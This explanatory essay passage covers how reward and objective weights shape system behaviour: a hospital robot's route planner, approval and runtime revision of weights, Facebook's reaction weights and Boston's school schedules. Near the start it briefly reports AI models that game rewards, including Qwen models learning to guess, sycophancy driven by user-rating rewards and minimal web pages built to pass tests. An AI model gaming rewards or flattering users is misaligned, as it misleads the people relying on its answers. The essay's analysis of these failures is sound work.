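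This success depends partly on the training method, which picks the highest-scoring answer from a fixed set, much as a planner does, and doesn't use group normalisation. The model also can't search for new ways to earn the reward, whereas the Qwen models did so when they learned to guess. Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge that their weights may have different effects in reinforcement learning and don't directly control behaviours missing from the list.

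### How far readable weights help

Readable weights make a bad incentive easier to find if each one refers to a specific behaviour. OpenAI knew it had added user ratings, but a weight labelled "user ratings" doesn't show how much of it rewards flattery. A separate weight on sycophancy would have shown this, as it did for Gemma.

Weights are much less useful for predicting what reinforcement learning will produce. The same weights, 0.9 and 0.1, preserved one model's mathematical ability and ruined another's. Using a single reward does not avoid the problem. In *WebUIProof*, Tsai, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained models to build web pages and found that a reward for passing interaction tests tends to produce minimal pages, while a reward for appearance does not ensure that the pages work.

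Developers can learn more by examining the weights together with the answers being scored. Before training, they can have the model write several hundred groups of answers and count how often each reward differs within a group. A reward that rarely differs will have little effect at any weight. If an easy side reward is often the only difference, a gate is safer than a small weight. Developers can then train two or three models with identical weights to see how much behaviour varies between runs. A change of weights means little if it alters behaviour by less than that.

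## Approving the weights and revising them in use

A bad weight in the hospital robot's planner is easy to correct, but this also means that anyone with access to the settings can, in seconds, change how the robot behaves on every later trip. The hospital therefore needs someone to approve the weights and a rule about who may change them afterwards.

Suppose the manager submits weights of 0.5 for time, 0.3 for collisions and 0.2 for intrusiveness, on the worst-cost scale. On the small map, the robot takes route A by 0.223 to 0.2. The approver can predict very little of what the robot will do from the three weights alone, and so should ask for a fuller record.

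| What to record | Entry for the hospital robot |
|---|---|
| Each weight with its range | Time 0.5 (0 to 4), collisions 0.3 (0 to 2), intrusiveness 0.2 (0 to 3) |
| The same trade-offs in physical units | Up to 1.6 extra units of distance to avoid both occupied locations, and up to 1.2 to avoid one unit of expected collision cost |
| The nearest critical weight | Moving about 1.5% of the total weight from collisions to intrusiveness switches the robot to route B |
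| Behaviour on maps that nobody used for tuning | The chosen route on each map, its costs and the main alternatives |
| Changes that require new tests | Any change to the map, the cost estimates, the planner or what the robot can do |

When the margin is as small as it is in the third entry, the approver should withhold approval until the manager has compared the two routes directly.

The unused maps matter because people who tune weights tend to fit them to the cases they watch, as the experts in the Hungry Thirsty experiment did. If the approver draws 59 maps at random from those the robot will encounter and finds no unacceptable route, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of such maps would produce one (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). Random maps will seldom include rare problems, so the approver should add some difficult maps, such as ones with a closed lift or a corridor full of beds. Someone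 also has to test for the fault that people fear. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, did not measure sycophancy.

### When the corridor changes

Suppose porters leave beds between locations 2 and 3, so that the partly blocked segment becomes fully blocked. Route A's expected collision cost rises from 1 to 2, the same as Route B's, and its total score falls to 0.073. Route B still scores 0.2, so the robot takes Route B even though nobody has changed the weights.

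The manager would probably accept that switch, since route A is no longer the safer one. The reverse switch is more worrying. If the approver had tested the robot while the beds were there, it would have avoided the occupied locations every time. Once a porter moved the beds, the robot would start driving through both occupied locations, even though its weights had passed every test.

A much smaller change is enough to make the robot switch routes. With these weights, it switches when route A's collision cost exceeds 1.155. Designers can find such a critical condition by holding the weights fixed and varying a cost, much as they find critical weights. If they add it to the record, monitoring software can request a review when a current estimate crosses that value.

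New software can also invalidate an approval, because a better planner or a new ability may allow routes that nobody reviewed. To reduce the work of retesting, the hospital can store the test maps with their approved routes, run the new version on all of them, and have the approver review only the routes that differ.

### Software that revises the weights

Sometimes the weights go out of date. A robot that switches from carrying linen to carrying glass vials should probably give more weight to avoiding collisions. Several researchers have built software that detects such changes and responds to them while the system runs.

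Garcia Paucar and Bencomo (2016), in *RE-PREF*, search for situations in which badly chosen weights make a system miss a change it needs or make one it doesn't need. They demonstrate the method on a system that keeps copies of data at remote sites. It uses a dynamic decision network, a model that links changing beliefs about the world to possible actions and their utilities. It also uses Bayesian surprise, which measures how far new evidence moves a belief. The usual formula adds up one term for each possibility:

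surprise = sum of (new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability))

On the small map, suppose the software assigns a 10% probability to the segment between locations 2 and 3 being fully blocked, and otherwise expects it to be partly blocked. If a sensor reading raises that probability to 20%, the surprise is only 0.06 bits, but route A's expected collision cost rises from 1.1 to 1.2 and the robot switches to B. If a later reading raises the probability from 20% to 80%, the surprise is 1.2 bits and the robot stays on B. Surprise alone is therefore a poor warning of changes in behaviour, and the decision network is also needed to work out how the new belief affects the plan.

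Later work changes the weights automatically. *Juggling Preferences in a World of Uncertainty* (2017) presents a method that reassesses them as evidence arrives from the running system, and reports early results in which decisions improved. *ARRoW*, by Bencomo, Garcia Paucar and Yuen, extends the idea to weights that no longer suit the evidence. Another approach gives each requirement its own reward and tunes the priorities separately, so people can see which priority changed. Its planner allows for uncertainty about the system's current state.

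Evidence about results does not show what people want, which is a difficulty for all of these methods. When the corridor filled with beds, the planner's old weights still produced a sensible response. Suppose the software also detects that collisions have become more frequent and moves 0.15 of the weight from intrusiveness to collisions. Route A now scores 0.073 and route B 0.05, so the robot goes back to A. Both routes have a collision cost of 2, so the robot is no safer than before, and it now drives through two occupied locations.

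In *Run-Time Adaptation of Quality Attributes for Automated Planning*, Wohlrab, Meira-Góes and Vierhauser (2022) involve people more directly. Stakeholders can enter new preferences and limits while the robot works, and engineers write rules that change the weights after particular events, for example by raising the weight on privacy when a person enters the area. The software then builds a new model and plans again.

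The researchers tried this on a map with six locations and three routes. The robot starts with equal weights. It then receives a valuable or dangerous item to carry, and the weights become 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for time and 0 for privacy.

| Route through | Collision cost | Travel time | Intrusiveness | Utility at equal weights | Utility at the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 3.414 | 3 | 0.243 | 0.607 |
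| 4 and 3 | 2 | 3.65 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 3.236 | 0 | 0.371 | 0.011 |

Under the new weights, the robot that adapts switches to the route through 2 and 3 and scores 0.607, while one that keeps its old plan scores 0.011. The adapting robot could not have scored lower than the other, because its planner searched for the highest score under those weights. Under the original weights, the new route is the worst of the three. Whether anyone is better off depends on whether the new weights are right, and the experiment, which involved no stakeholders, doesn't test that.

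In another scenario, a person makes location 5 unavailable. This removes the route with the highest collision cost and shrinks the range of the scale. Under the safety-first weights, the utility of the route through 2 and 3 drops from 0.607 to 0.457, although the route itself is unchanged. A hospital that set an alarm for total utility below 0.5, for example, would get a false warning.

The software resolves some conflicts between limits automatically. If one flexible limit sets a minimum speed of 2 metres per second and another sets a maximum of 1, a sample rule sets the speed to 1.5, which breaks both. Wohlrab and colleagues offer this only as a possible default for flexible limits. They leave conflicts between hard limits to stakeholders, and note that safety standards require people to assess changes that affect safety-critical constraints. But a rule that changes a weight can also make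 the robot less safe, even when no constraint changes. The hospital should therefore review changes to weights as carefully as changes to limits.

### Approving a range instead of a setting

If a robot can change its own weights, the hospital can approve a range of weights in advance. Approving a single setting is not enough. If the approver looked only at routes for weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a rule later sets them to 0.1, 0.9 and 0, the approval does not cover the new weights.

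With a weighted sum and a fixed map, the approver doesn't have to test every setting in the range. Because each plan's winning settings form a region without dents, a plan that wins at every corner of the permitted range also wins everywhere inside it. Suppose the hospital lets the software choose any weights that keep intrusiveness at 0.35 or more. This range has three corners:

| Weights (time, collisions, intrusiveness) | Route A | Route B |
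|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0, 0.35 | 0.095 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0.65, 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.35 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |

Route B wins at all three corners, so no permitted change of weights can send the robot through the occupied locations on this map. This guarantee holds only while the map stays the same. If someone clears every obstacle between locations 2 and 3, route A wins at the second corner by 0.65 to 0.35.

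Fixed profiles are simpler to approve. The hospital could keep one set of weights for ordinary loads and another for fragile ones, each with its own record, and let the software switch between them but not create a third. Wohlrab and colleagues review an earlier method that switches between variants of a utility function in a similar way. For any other change, the software can propose new weights and keep using the old ones until a person agrees.

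Even switching between approved profiles has consequences of its own. In *An Architectural Viewpoint for Benefit-Cost-Risk-Aware Decision-Making in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Weyns, Hezavehi and colleagues find that most self-adaptive systems choose whichever change promises the best results, and that only a few count the one-off cost of making it. For the robot, that cost might include confusion among nurses who have learned to keep a certain doorway clear. Weyns and colleagues argue for counting the risk to the system and its users as well. The system has to assess that risk itself in the time available, so designers must prepare the analysis before deployment.

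### Facebook's reaction weights

A company can revise weights in use without outside approval, as Facebook did with its News Feed. The feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of predicted reactions. When Facebook added emoji reactions alongside the like, its staff gave each one, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) explains that employees of such platforms usually set weights with the help of user trials, surveys and judgement.

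In 2018 Facebook reorganised the feed around "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation of internal documents, reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he wanted the change to strengthen bonds between users, and that the company was also worried about a fall in comments, likes and reshares. Facebook's points system gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment. According to CBS News' *Liberals to "Moscow Mitch," conservatives to QAnon*, another internal document gave a plain comment 15.

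One BuzzFeed post about things white people are guilty of saying drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. The formula gave 5 points to a share and 15 to a comment, whether hostile or friendly, so together they counted as much as 305,000 likes, before the multipliers for how closely people were connected.

The change partly worked by the company's own measures, as the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. But researchers at Facebook found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it earned points. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. A company spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

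Facebook's data scientists proposed several fixes. In spring 2020 the company reduced the boost for posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries. According to a memo, Zuckerberg would not extend the change if it meant "a material tradeoff" with the interaction measure. CBS News reports that Facebook also cut the weight on the angry reaction, from 5 to 1.5 according to a January 2020 memo, and then to zero in September 2020.

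Facebook could have calculated some of this earlier. Milli and colleagues replayed the original five-to-one weights on links that people shared on Facebook in 2017, from a dataset of about 70 million. They compared them with weights from a formula:

weight on a reaction ∝ (how well it indicates that users value the item) / (variance of its prediction)

A reaction that scores 0.8 for value with a variance of 4 gets a weight of 0.2 before normalisation, while one that scores 0.5 with a variance of 1 gets 0.5. The second reaction is a weaker sign of value but gets more weight because the software can predict it more reliably. For each month, the researchers calculated weights from the previous month's data and used them to rank the links that had at least 100,000 views. These weights produced more value for users than Facebook's did, with less misinformation and links to better-quality sites.

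The result on user value is weak evidence, because the researchers had to assume what users value. They treated the "love" reaction as the standard and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". The results on misinformation and site quality are stronger, since neither was used in the formula. They are also surprising, because the formula put most of its weight on "love" and "wow", and an internal Facebook memo from November 2019 linked "wow" to toxic and divisive content.

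A replay of old data also misses the most damaging effect, which is that publishers and parties changed their posts to suit the weights. A hospital's corridors don't change in response to a robot's weights. The theory in the same paper does include publishers who try to win reactions, but it holds the true value of each item fixed, so their efforts cancel out and users lose nothing. At Facebook, the posts themselves got nastier. To detect that, a company has to introduce new weights gradually and watch what people start to produce. The feed also weights reactions, which are only a proxy for what people care about, while the robot weights travel time, which the manager wants to reduce for its own sake.

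### Boston's school start times

Unlike Facebook, Boston's officials published the result before it took effect. In 2017 the city's public schools asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to redesign bus routes and school hours. The School Committee's policy called for later starts for older students, an earlier finish for young children, priority for medically fragile students and a fairer distribution of good hours. WHDH's *Boston Public Schools announce they will not change school start times* reproduces a letter in which the superintendent, Tommy Chang, restated these priorities. The researchers turned them into an optimisation problem.

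The schedule met those aims. According to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), about 54% of students in each major racial and ethnic group would have started between 8 and 9 a.m. Previously, white students had the largest share in that slot, at 39%. But the schedule would have changed 84% of start times, some by two hours or more, and some young children would have started at 7:15 instead of 9:30.

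Over 8,000 people signed a petition against the schedule. Many of the protesters came from wealthier areas, but civil rights groups also opposed it, because poorer households would struggle to adjust. About two weeks after the committee's unanimous vote, Chang withdrew the schedule, writing that it had caused "a more significant disruption to family schedules than we intended". The district kept the new bus routes, which save an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, and gave up as much as $15 million in further savings.

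Anyone with the old and new schedules could have foreseen the disruption by comparing them, and officials did report that most schools' schedules would have to change. The consultation, which reached about 10,000 people, hadn't effectively described how the changes would affect students' days, and families had no chance to try the model. The researchers could also have run it with more weight on stability to find out how much each reduction in disruption would reduce fairness and increase spending. At about half an hour per run, the 231 settings needed to cover three weights in steps of 0.05 would have taken just under five days. The Regulatory Review accepts that more stability would have meant less equity, so mapping the trade-offs would have informed the argument but not settled it.

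Two of the researchers, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin, later did much of this with San Francisco's schools. UVA Darden, where Delarue teaches, reports that a simpler estimate of bus costs cut each run of the scheduling algorithm to tens of seconds. Officials could tick constraints in a spreadsheet and see the best schedules that met them. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin report that the district changed the hours of all 133 schools in 2021 and saves over $5 million a year on transport. In a survey a year later, a majority of elementary school parents and staff appeared to approve.

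The tools may not fully explain the outcome, because California had passed a law requiring later starts and the pandemic had already disrupted families' routines by closing classrooms. Still, officials who can test a request immediately are less likely to approve a schedule they don't understand. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) extends the idea to software agents that discuss schedules in plain language. In a sample dialogue, a parent asks about an 8:40 start for one school, and the agent reports that the resulting district schedule would change schools' start times by an average of 11.5 minutes.

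Boston's schedule was a single plan, and families had about nine months' notice. The hospital robot may plan a new route every few minutes, and a patient may learn of a change only when the robot comes through the door. The hospital therefore needs to let ward staff immediately stop the robot or restore the last approved weights. Someone authorised to approve new weights then needs to review any complaint.
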